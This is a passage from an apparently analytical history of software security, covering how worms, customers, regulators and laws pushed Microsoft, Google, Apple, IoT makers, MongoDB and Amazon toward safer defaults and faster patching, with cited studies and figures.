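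People who never updated didn't get the new defaults either. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Jose Nazario of the network-security company Arbor Networks said Microsoft's figures showed a large group of people still running the original XP, without either service pack or automatic updates. In *Win32/Blaster*, a Microsoft study of the worm, Braverman said the company had by then added mechanisms to help prevent the class of flaw that Blaster exploited. The two accounts are compatible because a new default protects only the computers it reaches.

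### Customers and competitors

The clearest market pressure came from Gartner, a research company that advises large organisations on what technology to buy. On 19 September 2001, the day after Nimda appeared, its analyst John Pescatore recommended that businesses hit by both Code Red and Nimda immediately look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. He named iPlanet and Apache, a free program that usually ran on Unix or Linux. He argued that businesses should count constant patching as part of the cost of owning the product, and doubted that the attacks would end until Microsoft rewrote the server.

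This was a serious threat because customers could act on it. Replacing a web server is much easier than replacing the operating system on every desk, and Apache already ran more websites than Microsoft's server did. Microsoft had less competition on the desktop, though the city of Munich chose Linux for about 14,000 computers in May 2003. Munich mainly wanted to control its costs and depend less on one supplier, so its choice is good evidence that Microsoft had a rival to worry about but weak evidence that customers were leaving over security.

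Large customers could also hurt Microsoft by delaying contracts. In October 2003 the company told investors that Blaster had held up some multi-year agreements because customers and its own sales staff had been busy dealing with the worm. Evidence that an attack cost a company business in the same quarter is rarely this direct, although Microsoft didn't publish a separate figure for the loss. Ballmer's plan came at the start of the next quarter and addressed complaints that patches arrived too often and were hard to install.

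### Regulators, courts and government buyers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took up a different product, Microsoft's Passport service for signing in to many websites with one account. Privacy groups complained about Passport in July 2001, and on 8 August 2002 the FTC announced a settlement of charges that Microsoft had overstated the service's security and privacy. The FTC did not allege that anyone had broken into it. The order, which became final that December, required Microsoft to run a comprehensive security programme for Passport and similar services, with an independent assessment every two years for 20 years.

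The order made Passport's security a legal obligation, but it did not mention firewalls in Windows or services in Server 2003, and it came after Gates's memo and the review. The investigation had begun earlier and may have made executives more careful, particularly about privacy, which Gates discussed in the memo.

The lawsuit most closely related to the worms was a proposed class action filed in Los Angeles at the end of September 2003. The plaintiff, a victim of identity theft, argued that Microsoft's dominance and insecure software put millions of people at risk, and that its security warnings helped attackers but were too complicated for ordinary users. Her lawyers relied on California consumer law to get around the disclaimers in software licences. If she had won, Microsoft might have had to bear some of the losses that Anderson thought vendors were escaping. But no court is known to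 have held the company liable for damage caused by the five worms.

Government buyers also wanted better security, but their formal rules suited the problem poorly. From July 2002, US agencies had to choose evaluated products for national-security systems. Windows 2000 passed a Common Criteria evaluation that October, and Blaster infected it ten months later. The evaluation applied to a specified configuration, much like the C2 ratings of the 1990s. John Gilligan, chief information officer of the US Air Force, may have had more influence than the formal rules when he said publicly in early 2002 that the Air Force would give its business to suppliers with better security.

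The Justice Department sued Microsoft for antitrust violations in 1998. The two sides settled in November 2001, and a judge approved most of the settlement a year later. The terms dealt with competition and barely touched security. The case may have slowed some hardening, because adding a better firewall or antivirus program to Windows would hurt the companies that sold such products and invite another complaint about bundling.

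### Which pressure came first

| Change | First public commitment | Pressure before it | Pressure after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-down web server | October 2001 | Code Red, Nimda, Gartner's advice, the Passport complaint | Gilligan's warning, the FTC order, the class action |
| Security review of Windows | January 2002 | All of the above, and the flaw in XP | Gilligan's warning, the FTC order, the class action |
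| Firewall on by default in XP | October 2003 | Slammer, Blaster, delayed contracts, the FTC order, the class action | Sasser |

The FTC order and the class action came too late to have caused the first two changes. The class action preceded Ballmer's announcement of the third by nine days, which is very little time to plan a release of that size. Newspapers had already reported in August, soon after Blaster, that Microsoft was considering turning on automatic updates by default. Sasser arrived while Microsoft was testing the service pack, so at most it encouraged Microsoft to finish the service pack and customers to install it.

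The content of Microsoft's changes is better evidence of what prompted them than their dates are. Gartner complained about the web server, and Microsoft locked it down. Blaster reached home computers through a service that had to stay on, and Microsoft put a firewall in front of that service. The FTC demanded audits of an online account system, but those audits would not have stopped any of the five worms.

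Even so, customers may get too much of the credit. Companies make decisions before they announce them, and Microsoft already had a team working on Windows security before Code Red. Legal pressure can also influence a company before a case is filed. A week before Gates's memo, a panel of the US National Academies suggested that lawmakers consider making software vendors liable for insecure products, and Microsoft's executives may have wanted to head that off. They also had good reason to cite customers rather than lawyers when explaining their decisions, so the memo does not settle why they acted.

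The inequality from Anderson's argument doesn't help decide between the two explanations either, because customers who threaten to leave and courts that award damages both raise the vendor's share of the loss. A third possibility is that Microsoft could set strict defaults because it had won the market. Its dominance probably made broken programs easier to tolerate, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft already dominated desktop computers in October 2001, when it shipped XP with the firewall off.

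Linux offers a partial comparison. In January 2001 the Ramen worm attacked versions 6.2 and 7.0 of Red Hat's Linux, and in April Red Hat released version 7.1 with a firewall setup in its installer. Red Hat faced no FTC order or consumer class action, but its customers could easily switch to another version of Linux. The firewall may have been planned before the worm, since the release came only three months later, and one small competitor is limited evidence. Still, the example suggests that a vendor can tighten its defaults without a legal threat when its customers can leave.

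## Routine patching and its measured effects, 2003 to 2022

After the worms of 2001 to 2004, Microsoft turned patching from an emergency measure into a monthly routine. Over the next two decades, software vendors also began to install updates automatically, look for errors more systematically during development, and pay outsiders who reported flaws. Researchers who tried to measure whether this made software safer found that people can clear old code of flaws over many years, but that new code brings new ones. Some dangerous default settings survived for most of the period, because patches repair flaws and these settings worked as intended.

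### A fixed day for patches

Until 2003 Microsoft released patches at irregular intervals. Microsoft acknowledges in *Reflecting on 20 years of Patch Tuesday* (2023) that this made it hard for administrators to install critical patches in time. According to Microsoft's *Inside the MSRC* (2018), the company changed to a monthly schedule in September 2003, and regular releases began in October. They come out on the second Tuesday of the month, known as Patch Tuesday.

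When patches come out on a fixed day each month, a company can schedule staff and an outage in advance, test the patches together and restart each machine once. *Modeling the Security Ecosystem* (2009) cites a result by the economist Cavusoglu that society loses least when vendors' release cycles match customers' update cycles.

The drawback of the schedule is that a patch completed on a random day waits about 15 days for the next release. In the exposure formula from the first section, each vulnerable installation is exposed for d + h / ln 2 days, where d is the vendor's delay and h is the time in which half of the remaining users update. If attackers already know the flaw, the schedule adds 15 days to d, so it reduces exposure only if it shortens h by more than 15 × ln 2, or about 10 days. If nobody else knows the flaw, waiting adds little risk. Microsoft therefore releases patches early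 for some flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It did so in October 2008, but a month later the Conficker worm exploited the same flaw, and it eventually infected millions of computers that still lacked the patch.

A fixed release day also helps attackers. They can compare the patched file with the old one, see which instructions changed and work out the flaw. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Using the patches for five Microsoft programs, their tools produced inputs that triggered the flaws, taking minutes for each. Administrators came to call the day after the release "Exploit Wednesday". An attacker who knows of a flaw that Microsoft doesn't can also wait until just after Patch Tuesday to use it, which leaves the most time before the next scheduled patches.

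Attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied, according to research described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

### Updates without asking

Patches are installed sooner when updating is automatic. Google's Chrome browser, released in 2008, updated itself without asking, while its competitors asked the user or required a fresh download. Duebendorfer and Frei compared them in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), using the version numbers that browsers reported to Google's servers. Three weeks after a new version came out, 97% of Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera.

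An operating system is harder to update this way because more programs depend on it and many updates need a restart. In 2015, Microsoft nevertheless removed the option to refuse updates in the home edition of Windows 10. The risk became clear in October 2018, when Microsoft withdrew a large update that had deleted some users' files. That update mostly added features, but losing files to any update gives people a reason to delay the next one.

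Maruccia, in *Microsoft reflects on 20 years of Windows Patch Tuesday*, puts the number of Windows devices in monthly use at 1.4 billion, so a patch that misses 1% of them leaves 14 million unpatched. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers, 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The worm spread through an obsolete file-sharing component of Windows that few people needed but that was still on by default. That autumn Microsoft stopped installing the component in new versions of Windows.

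### Fewer errors, and errors that are harder to exploit

Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle compulsory for most of its products in 2004 and, by its own timeline, published it in 2008. The process includes the threat models and code searches of the 2002 review and also bans a list of functions that often cause memory overflows. Testers feed the program malformed input to see whether it crashes, a method called fuzzing. Security staff review the product before release, and the product team prepares a plan for handling security reports that arrive afterwards.

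Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, was the first desktop Windows to go through the whole process. Microsoft counted 66 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in Vista's first year and 119 in XP's. The lower count is consistent with better code, but Microsoft did the counting, and researchers may have searched one system harder than the other.

Microsoft also made the remaining memory errors harder to exploit. XP Service Pack 2 added a protection Microsoft calls Data Execution Prevention (DEP), which stops the processor from running code in memory marked as data. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, which the processor still runs.

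Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which Microsoft added in Vista, makes those fragments hard to find by loading programs and libraries at random addresses. A library in Vista could start at one of 256 positions, and a wrong guess usually crashed the program. An attacker could still succeed by using a second flaw that revealed an address, or a library that did not support ASLR. Both measures make many memory errors harder to exploit, including ones nobody has found yet, but they do not remove the errors.

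### Disclosure deadlines and rewards

When a researcher publishes a flaw right away, attackers learn about it along with users, but a vendor may do nothing about a flaw reported privately. In 2000 CERT adopted a compromise policy of normally publishing flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether publishing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website where people often published flaws immediately. Publication made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the 137% applies to the chance of a patch on any given day, and that chance is constant over time, the two results imply an average wait of about 50 days without publication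 and 21 days with it. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than others.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software-engineering data, plotted data from the same researchers and found that the raw curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Raw curves can mislead, because private reports will seem to get faster treatment if people report the most severe flaws privately and vendors fix those first. A comparison that accounts for severity is more informative, though published flaws may still differ in other ways from those kept private.

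Even if publishing a flaw speeds up the patch, it may not make users safer, because attackers can learn of the flaw while the vendor is still working on it. Giving the vendor a deadline before publication reduces this risk. The vendor still has a reason to hurry, and if it finishes in time, a patch is available by the time the flaw becomes public.

In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and gives vendors 90 days to fix them before it publishes the details. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to fix it on Patch Tuesday, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A month later it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch already scheduled. By Project Zero's count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Vendors may fix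 flaws reported by others more slowly, because Project Zero is well known and they had learned to take its deadlines seriously.

Vendors also began to pay for reports of security flaws. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its browser in 1995, followed by Mozilla in 2004 and Google in 2010. Microsoft waited until 2013, then offered up to $100,000 for new techniques that defeated protections such as DEP and ASLR. A new technique was worth more to Microsoft than a single flaw because blocking it could protect many programs at once.

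### What disclosure costs the vendor

Anderson had argued that vendors bear too little of the loss from insecure software. Telang and Wattal looked for part of that loss in share prices in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* (2007). They collected 147 announcements of vulnerabilities from newspapers and industry sources, and calculated the abnormal return, which is the part of the day's price change that movements in the wider market don't explain:

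abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

On the day a flaw was announced, the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average, after adjusting for how its shares normally move with the market. The loss was larger for severe flaws, flaws that had no patch yet, smaller vendors, and vendors in competitive markets.

For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.6% fall in share price is a loss of $600 million in market value, six times what Microsoft said it had spent on its security review of Windows in 2002. But the sample is weighted towards flaws that newspapers chose to cover, and a fall that reverses within days costs the company little. Anthony Bettini of the security firm McAfee found that Microsoft's shares were routinely lower on Patch Tuesdays, according to TechCentral.ie's *Security disclosures tip the stock market* (2008), but the movements were small and short-lived.

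The larger falls in competitive markets fit the idea that vendors suffer more when customers can leave. The larger falls when no patch is available give vendors a reason to fix flaws quickly, but also to keep them secret until a patch is ready.

### Whether old flaws run out

Patching individual flaws makes a product much safer only if the supply of flaws is limited. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted that it was. In three of the four operating systems he examined, he could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate. If so, finding and publishing flaws might help attackers more than it improves the software.

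*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) used more precise data. It studied OpenBSD because the project's developers had long given priority to security. If even OpenBSD was not improving, less careful projects presumably weren't either. The study used the project's records to trace 140 vulnerabilities, reported between May 1998 and November 2005, to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998, and the paper calls them foundational.

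Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow decline. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these flaws, and possibly longer, because some remained undiscovered.

To describe the decline, Ozment and Schechter tried seven models from reliability engineering. Only one, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted acceptably. In this model each report lowers the rate of further reports by a fixed proportion:

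rate after n reports = initial rate × e^(−θn)

The fitted rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, or from about one every 20 days to one every 42. With 87 reports, θ is about 0.0087, so each report lowered the rate by slightly under 1%. Halving the rate again would take about 80 more reports and, because reports would keep getting rarer, about 13 more years. The researchers estimated that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws by the end of the study. That estimate is less certain than the decline because it depends on the only model that fitted the data.

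Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so fewer reports might mean less searching. They also grouped related flaws together, which may exaggerate the improvement. On the other hand, they ignored protections such as randomised memory, which make flaws less dangerous without reducing their number.

The same study found no clear sign that developers were writing safer code. The foundational code had 8.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, while the code added in the next two versions had 33.0 and 21.8. The higher rates may be partly because the new code included encryption software, which attracts people looking for flaws. Code added in later versions generally had lower rates, but people had had less time to search it. In 2005, at least 61% of the code was still unchanged since 1998, which helps explain how the whole system could improve without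 better new code.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They concluded that both products became more secure with age but that current developers did not necessarily write more secure code. They found 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD over 22 years, about 12 a year, compared with about 19 a year over the shorter period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The two teams collected their data differently, so the comparison is rough. Developers of both products kept making similar mistakes, particularly in managing memory, and these remained a main cause of flaws even though patches had removed many of them.

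OpenBSD and Firefox are unusually well maintained. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general rise or fall in security bugs across a large collection of projects, although some individual projects had strong trends. Better maintenance can also raise bug counts. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 drew attention to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, its developers tripled their monthly changes to the code and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016.

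### Infection rates by version of Windows

Users care more about whether their computers get infected than about how many flaws remain. Microsoft had data on infections from its Malicious Software Removal Tool, a free program that it distributes through Windows updates. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report 7* defines the tool's usual measure as the number of computers cleaned per thousand runs.

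In the first half of 2007, Microsoft cleaned 60% fewer computers running Vista than XP with Service Pack 2. Tom's Hardware reported a later set of quarterly figures, from after the release of Windows 7:

| Version | Infected per 1,000 (32-bit) | Infected per 1,000 (64-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| XP Service Pack 2 | 19.3 | – |
| XP Service Pack 3 | 15.9 | – |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Vista Service Pack 2 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
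| Windows 7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

eWeek's *Microsoft's Security Report Finds Enterprises Vulnerable to Worms* gives a wider range for an earlier period, from 21.7 for XP Service Pack 1 to 1.4 for the 64-bit version of Windows 7.

People who bought a new version may have been more careful than those who kept an old one. Microsoft suggested that 64-bit versions appealed to more technical users. But Microsoft (2013) reported that in the first half of 2013, 12% to 20% of computers on each supported version of Windows encountered malware, while XP's infection rate was six times that of Windows 8. If users of old and new versions encountered malware about equally often, careless browsing cannot explain most of the difference. However, the encounter figures came only from computers running Microsoft's security products, so they may not represent all users.

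The ranking changed at the end of 2013, when infection rates were 2.42% for Windows XP, 2.59% for Windows 7 and 3.24% for Vista, according to ITPro's *Windows XP has lower infection rate than Vista and 7*. BetaNews' *Windows 7 shows higher infection rates than XP in last quarter* (2014) reports that the overall rate had risen from 5.6 to 17.8 per thousand in one quarter, mainly because of Rotbrow, a program that claimed to protect the browser. TechRadar's *Windows 7 and Vista 'more at risk' to viruses than XP* quotes Microsoft's response that deception works on anyone and that the tool was still clearing a backlog of old infections. Both points are reasonable, but they also apply to the years when the figures favoured new versions. The measure depends on which malware the tool recognises, and Microsoft chose that list, ran the tool and published the results.

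The clearest evidence that a default setting affected infections comes from a change to versions of Windows already in use. AutoRun let a program on a USB stick start almost by itself, and Conficker used it to spread. Windows 7 shipped without this behaviour for USB sticks, and in February 2011 Microsoft sent the same change to XP and Vista as an automatic update. Microsoft reported that by May, infections by malware that abused AutoRun had fallen by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista compared with 2010. These are again Microsoft's own measurements, but the update reached people who had not bought a new computer, so differences between buyers are a less likely explanation.

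### Account prompts in Vista

Unlike XP, Vista gave programs ordinary rights even when an administrator started them. This feature, User Account Control, prompted the user for approval when a program needed more rights. Microsoft wanted to protect users and to pressure developers, whose customers would complain if a program kept causing prompts.

The pressure on developers worked. According to Microsoft's usage data, the number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. Windows itself caused about 40% of the prompts. The prompts were less successful at helping users make decisions. Users approved about 90% of them, which is weak evidence by itself because most of the programs were probably harmless. But in a Microsoft laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why a prompt had appeared. Microsoft concluded that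 people were approving prompts out of habit.

In Windows 7, released in October 2009, Microsoft stopped asking for approval by default when users changed most Windows settings. During testing, two bloggers showed that a malicious program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn off User Account Control, because that was also a Windows setting. Microsoft then required approval for that change. Others found ways to run code inside Windows programs that no longer needed approval, but Microsoft kept the looser default, saying that the prompts were not meant to be a strict security boundary. The looser default interrupted users less but gave malware a new way around the prompts. Most programs now ran with ordinary rights, however, and users kept that improvement even though many of them never read the warnings.

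### Apple's turn

Macs had attracted little malware, and Apple had advertised this. In early 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 600,000 Macs through a flaw in Java, a system for running programs inside web pages. Oracle, which maintains Java, had released a patch for Windows in February. Apple, which distributed its own version of Java for Macs, released its patch 49 days later. Apple's later updates also turned off Java in the browser for people who hadn't used it recently.

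Apple had announced Gatekeeper in February 2012, before the large outbreak, so Flashback cannot have been the only reason for it. Gatekeeper came out that July and by default blocked downloaded programs unless they came from Apple's store or a developer registered with Apple, though users could override the block. In 2015 Apple added System Integrity Protection, which prevents even an administrator from changing core system files. Turning it off requires restarting the computer in a special recovery mode, so a user can't disable it just by clicking a button in a malicious program.

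### Office macros

Microsoft took much longer to adopt a strict default for macros, small programs that companies embed in Office documents to automate spreadsheets and forms. The first widespread macro virus, Concept, infected Word documents in 1995. In March 1999 another, Melissa, emailed itself to the first 50 people in a victim's address book.

Microsoft added warnings about macros and changed them several times. By 2010, Office opened documents with macros disabled and showed a yellow bar with a button to enable them. Criminals put instructions in the document telling readers to click the button, often claiming that the text would otherwise be unreadable. In 2016, Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but each company had to turn it on.

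In February 2022 Microsoft announced that this block would become the default. Windows labels files that come from the internet, and Office would block macros in labelled files. The new warning had no button to enable macros, so a user who needed one had to open the file's properties and remove the label. Microsoft began the rollout in April, reversed it in early July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month.

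Anderson's argument about incentives helps explain the 27-year delay. The victims bore most of the losses from macro viruses, while Microsoft would have had to deal with every paying customer whose spreadsheet stopped working. Few companies could easily leave Office, so Gartner's 2001 advice to switch web servers had no real equivalent. Ransomware probably changed these incentives, because criminals who got in through one document could now shut down a whole company.

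The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of macros in email campaigns fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. Most of the fall came before the new default reached all users, so attackers were probably responding to the announcement and to Microsoft's earlier decision to disable an older kind of macro. Over the same period, their use of container files such as disk images and compressed archives rose by nearly 175%. Windows often failed to label the files inside a disk image as coming from the internet, and Microsoft did not patch this flaw until November 2022.

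## Phones, connected devices and cloud services, 2008 to 2024

Microsoft could send a patch directly to most copies of Windows. Many later products were harder to patch, because several companies had to cooperate on each update or because nobody had planned for updates. The products also differed in who was harmed when an attacker exploited a flaw.

| Product | Who could deliver a fix | Who bore most of the loss |
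|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple | The owner |
| Android phone | Google, the chip maker, the manufacturer and the carrier, in turn | The owner |
| Home camera or router | The manufacturer, if it had built in a way to update | Strangers whose websites the device attacked |
| MongoDB database on a company's own server | MongoDB, once an administrator installed the new version | The company and the people in its records |
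| Amazon storage bucket | Amazon for the defaults, the customer for its own settings | Mostly the people in the customer's records |
| Microsoft's hosted email | Microsoft | The customer |

### Android's long route to the owner

Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it can offer an update to every supported phone on the same day. Google writes Android, but other companies make most of the phones. A fix from Google went first to the chip maker, which adapted it to its hardware, then to the manufacturer, which merged it into its own modified version of Android, and then to the carrier, which tested it on its network. The vendor delay d in the exposure formula was therefore a sum:

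d = d(Google) + d(chip maker) + d(manufacturer) + d(carrier)

With hypothetical delays of 5, 30, 40 and 20 days, the phone's owner must wait 95 days to install the fix. Halving Google's 5-day delay would shorten the wait by only 2.5 days. If the manufacturer had stopped supporting the model, the fix would never arrive.

Phone manufacturers had little incentive to release updates quickly. They earned most of their money when they sold the phone, each update required engineering and testing, and an owner with an outdated phone might buy a new one.

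In February 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with HTC, its first action against a phone maker over insecure software. Android apps need the user's permission to record audio or send text messages. According to the FTC, HTC had added programs with flaws that let other apps bypass these permissions on millions of phones. The commission also alleged that HTC had not adequately trained its engineers, had not tested its software for flaws, and had no process for handling outsiders' reports of flaws.

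The order required HTC to develop and release patches, set up a security programme and submit to an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. Microsoft had accepted similar assessments in the Passport case, but the HTC order added a duty to patch products customers already owned. *A Duty to Patch?*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies the case as the commission's first enforcement action against a mobile device manufacturer. HTC still needed the carriers to help deliver the patches. The flaws were in HTC's own additions, so the order did little for the much larger number of fixes that started at Google.

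### Stagefright and the monthly bulletins

In April 2015 Joshua Drake of the security company Zimperium reported several flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that reads video files. An attacker could send a video message to a phone number, and many phones would process the video before the owner opened it. Zimperium estimated that 950 million devices were vulnerable. Drake included patches with his report, and Google added them to its own code within two days. Most phones still had none of the patches when he made the flaws public in late July.

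In August, Google began monthly security updates for its Nexus phones, with a public bulletin listing the flaws, and Samsung and LG promised monthly updates too. One of the first patches was incomplete. Researchers at Exodus Intelligence showed that a modified video still triggered the flaw, and Google had to fix it again.

Google later said it knew of no confirmed infections through Stagefright. The pressure on Google therefore came from publicity and the number of exposed phones, whereas Microsoft hardened Windows after its customers had suffered several outbreaks. Besides fixing the individual flaws, Google split the media software into separate sandboxes in Android 7.0, released in 2016, so that an attacker who took over the video reader could no longer reach the camera. It also compiled the code with checks for the arithmetic errors behind several of the flaws.

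From late 2015, Android phones displayed the date of their latest security patches. If accurate, this date gave buyers some of the information that Anderson thought they lacked. In 2018 the German company Security Research Labs, which had examined software from about 1,200 phones, reported that some manufacturers had moved the date forward without including all the patches. Phones from the worst of these manufacturers typically lacked four or more.

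### Project Treble and the 2018 report

Google tried to get updates to phones faster with Project Treble, introduced in Android 8.0 in 2017. Treble puts a fixed interface between Android and the code specific to each chip. A manufacturer can update Android above this interface without waiting for the chip maker to rework its drivers. Updates still had to go through the manufacturer and the carrier.

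By Google's count, 8.9% of Android devices were running Android 8 about a year after its release, and 22.6% were running Android 9 after a similar period. Treble probably explains part of the increase, because many of the phones that moved to Android 9 were the first to ship with Treble. But more than 80% of Apple's devices were running that year's version of iOS by then. These figures measure adoption of new operating system versions, and a phone can receive security patches without moving to a new version.

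The FTC published a report on mobile security updates in February 2018. It had questioned eight manufacturers in May 2016, before Treble existed, and Hunton's *FTC Recommends Steps to Improve Mobile Device Security Update Practices* says it also used information from six carriers. National Law Review summarises the main findings: updates took a long time largely because manufacturers customised the operating system for each device, and manufacturers were uneven in adopting measures to streamline the process. Reed Smith (2018) noted that devices stayed vulnerable either because nobody issued an update or because users did not approve the one they were offered. Zeman (2018), in *FTC Wants Mobile Industry to Be Better At Security Updates*, reported that many devices received updates infrequently, if at all, and that manufacturers often broke their promises.

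The commission recommended faster updates and clearer information about when support would end, but it did not order anyone to follow this advice. In 2019 Google began sending updates for some parts of Android, including the media software, through its app store, so those updates no longer had to go through the manufacturer and the carrier. Google and Samsung eventually competed on support as well. Google promised seven years of updates for its new phones in October 2023, and Samsung matched this for its most expensive models three months later.

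Google also reduced the number of memory errors that needed patches by writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. By Google's figures, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. This fits what Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD, where reports of flaws in the original code declined as it aged. A vendor may therefore get most of the benefit of a safer language without rewriting all its old code.

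### Factory passwords and the Mirai botnet

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker controls remotely. In August 2016 the Mirai malware began to build one from home cameras, video recorders and routers. Many of these devices ran telnet, an old remote-login service, and accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. Manufacturers had given every unit of a model the same username and password.

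A device infected with Mirai probed random addresses for telnet. When it found another device, it tried username and password combinations from a list of 62, such as "admin" with "admin". If one worked, the infected device reported the address to a server, which logged in and installed Mirai. The attackers did not need to exploit a memory overflow or other programming error. Some owners could not have prevented the infection even if they had known about it, because the settings page changed a different password and the telnet password was fixed in the device's software. Restarting the device removed Mirai, but another infected device could find it again within minutes.

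*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) measured a peak of about 600,000 infected devices. On 20 September 2016, attackers used the botnet to send about 620 gigabits of traffic per second to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. The company that had been protecting his site for free then stopped protecting it. A month later, a Mirai attack on Dyn, which helped browsers find the addresses of websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The security-ratings company BitSight later found that about 14,500 domains, 8% of those it was tracking, had stopped using Dyn.

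The owners of the cameras hardly noticed. Researchers at Berkeley estimated that the attack on Krebs cost the owners of the 24,000 devices about $324,000 in electricity and internet traffic, or $13.50 each. An owner with an unlimited connection would have paid much less. The cameras still worked, so their owners had no reason to complain, and few buyers would have paid extra for a camera that was less likely to be used in an attack on somebody else. The manufacturer's share of the loss in the inequality for shipping early was close to zero. The security writer Bruce Schneier told Congress that November that the market could not fix this, because neither the buyer nor the seller cared.

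The arrangement also made the FTC's usual approach harder. The commission sued the router and camera maker D-Link in January 2017 over weak security, including fixed passwords. A judge dismissed the claim that D-Link had treated customers unfairly, because the commission had not identified any customer who had been harmed. D-Link settled the remaining claims in 2019 and agreed to a security programme.

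Publicity prompted Xiongmai, a Chinese company whose components were in many of the infected devices, to recall some of its cameras in the United States. The company said its newer products no longer had the problem, but this did not fix the older ones people already owned.

### Two laws against shared passwords

California's SB-327 (2018), in force since January 2020, requires manufacturers to give a connected device "reasonable" security features appropriate to what it does and the information it handles. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the manufacturer can meet this requirement by giving each unit its own password or by making the user set up a new way of logging in before first use. Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce the law, so neither the device's owner nor a company like Dyn can sue under it.

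The security researcher Robert Graham objected that a device often has several login systems. A manufacturer could give the settings page a unique password and still use the same telnet password on every device. The general requirement of reasonable security might cover that case, but the manufacturer could argue that it had done what the law describes.

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act (2022) is more specific, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. A manufacturer must give each device a unique password or let the user define one, and unique passwords must not be easy to guess from a serial number or a simple counter. The password rule also covers preinstalled software, which seems to meet Graham's objection. The manufacturer must publish a contact for vulnerability reports and tell buyers how long it will provide security updates, though that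 period can be very short. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further, and most of its duties will apply from December 2027.

There is little evidence of compliance. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that the share of manufacturers with a public way to report vulnerabilities rose from less than 10% in 2018 to about 27% in 2022. This increase came before the British rules took effect, though manufacturers knew by then that rules were likely. Neither law had led to a publicly known fine by the end of 2024.

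Both laws also apply only to devices that companies sell after the rules begin. In October 2024 Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, recorded a 5.6-terabit-per-second attack from a descendant of Mirai. It was nine times the size of the attack on Krebs and came from only about 13,000 devices.

### MongoDB's open databases

MongoDB, a popular free database, originally accepted connections by default from any machine that could reach it, not just the one it ran on, and required no password. This was convenient for programmers testing an application, but anyone who then put the same setup on the internet made the whole database public.

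In 2012 a user asked MongoDB to change the default. The company changed it in 2014, but only in its standard Linux packages, and people who installed the software in other ways still got the open default. In 2015 John Matherly, who runs the search engine Shodan, found about 30,000 databases that anyone could read.

Around the end of 2016, criminals began deleting MongoDB databases that had been left open to the internet and leaving notes that demanded bitcoin for the data's return. By mid-January 2017, researchers had counted about 27,000 wiped databases. Some victims who paid got nothing back, because the attackers had never made a copy or because a second gang had replaced the first gang's note with its own. In version 3.6, released in late 2017, MongoDB made its software accept only local connections by default, however people installed it. The company had gone public that October, which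 gave it another reason to care about its reputation.

The new default still did not require a password. A user who opened the database to the network without setting one was as exposed as before, and existing databases kept their old settings. In July 2020 an attacker left ransom notes on about 22,900 MongoDB databases, nearly half of those reachable on the internet. People later left AI model servers open in much the same way.

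### Amazon's storage buckets

Amazon's storage service, S3, launched in 2006 with the safer default, under which only the owner could read a new bucket (a container for files). Customers then opened buckets by mistake. Some thought the option to give access to "authenticated users" covered only their own staff, but it covered anyone with an Amazon cloud account. In June 2017 a researcher found the personal details of 198 million American voters in a bucket that a political data company had left open.

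Amazon first tried to warn people, emailing customers with open buckets in 2017 and adding a bright "public" label to its control panel. In November 2018 it introduced a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides any other setting that would open a bucket to the public. In April 2023 Amazon began turning it on for all new buckets. Until then it had been on by default only for buckets created in the control panel, and many companies create theirs with scripts.

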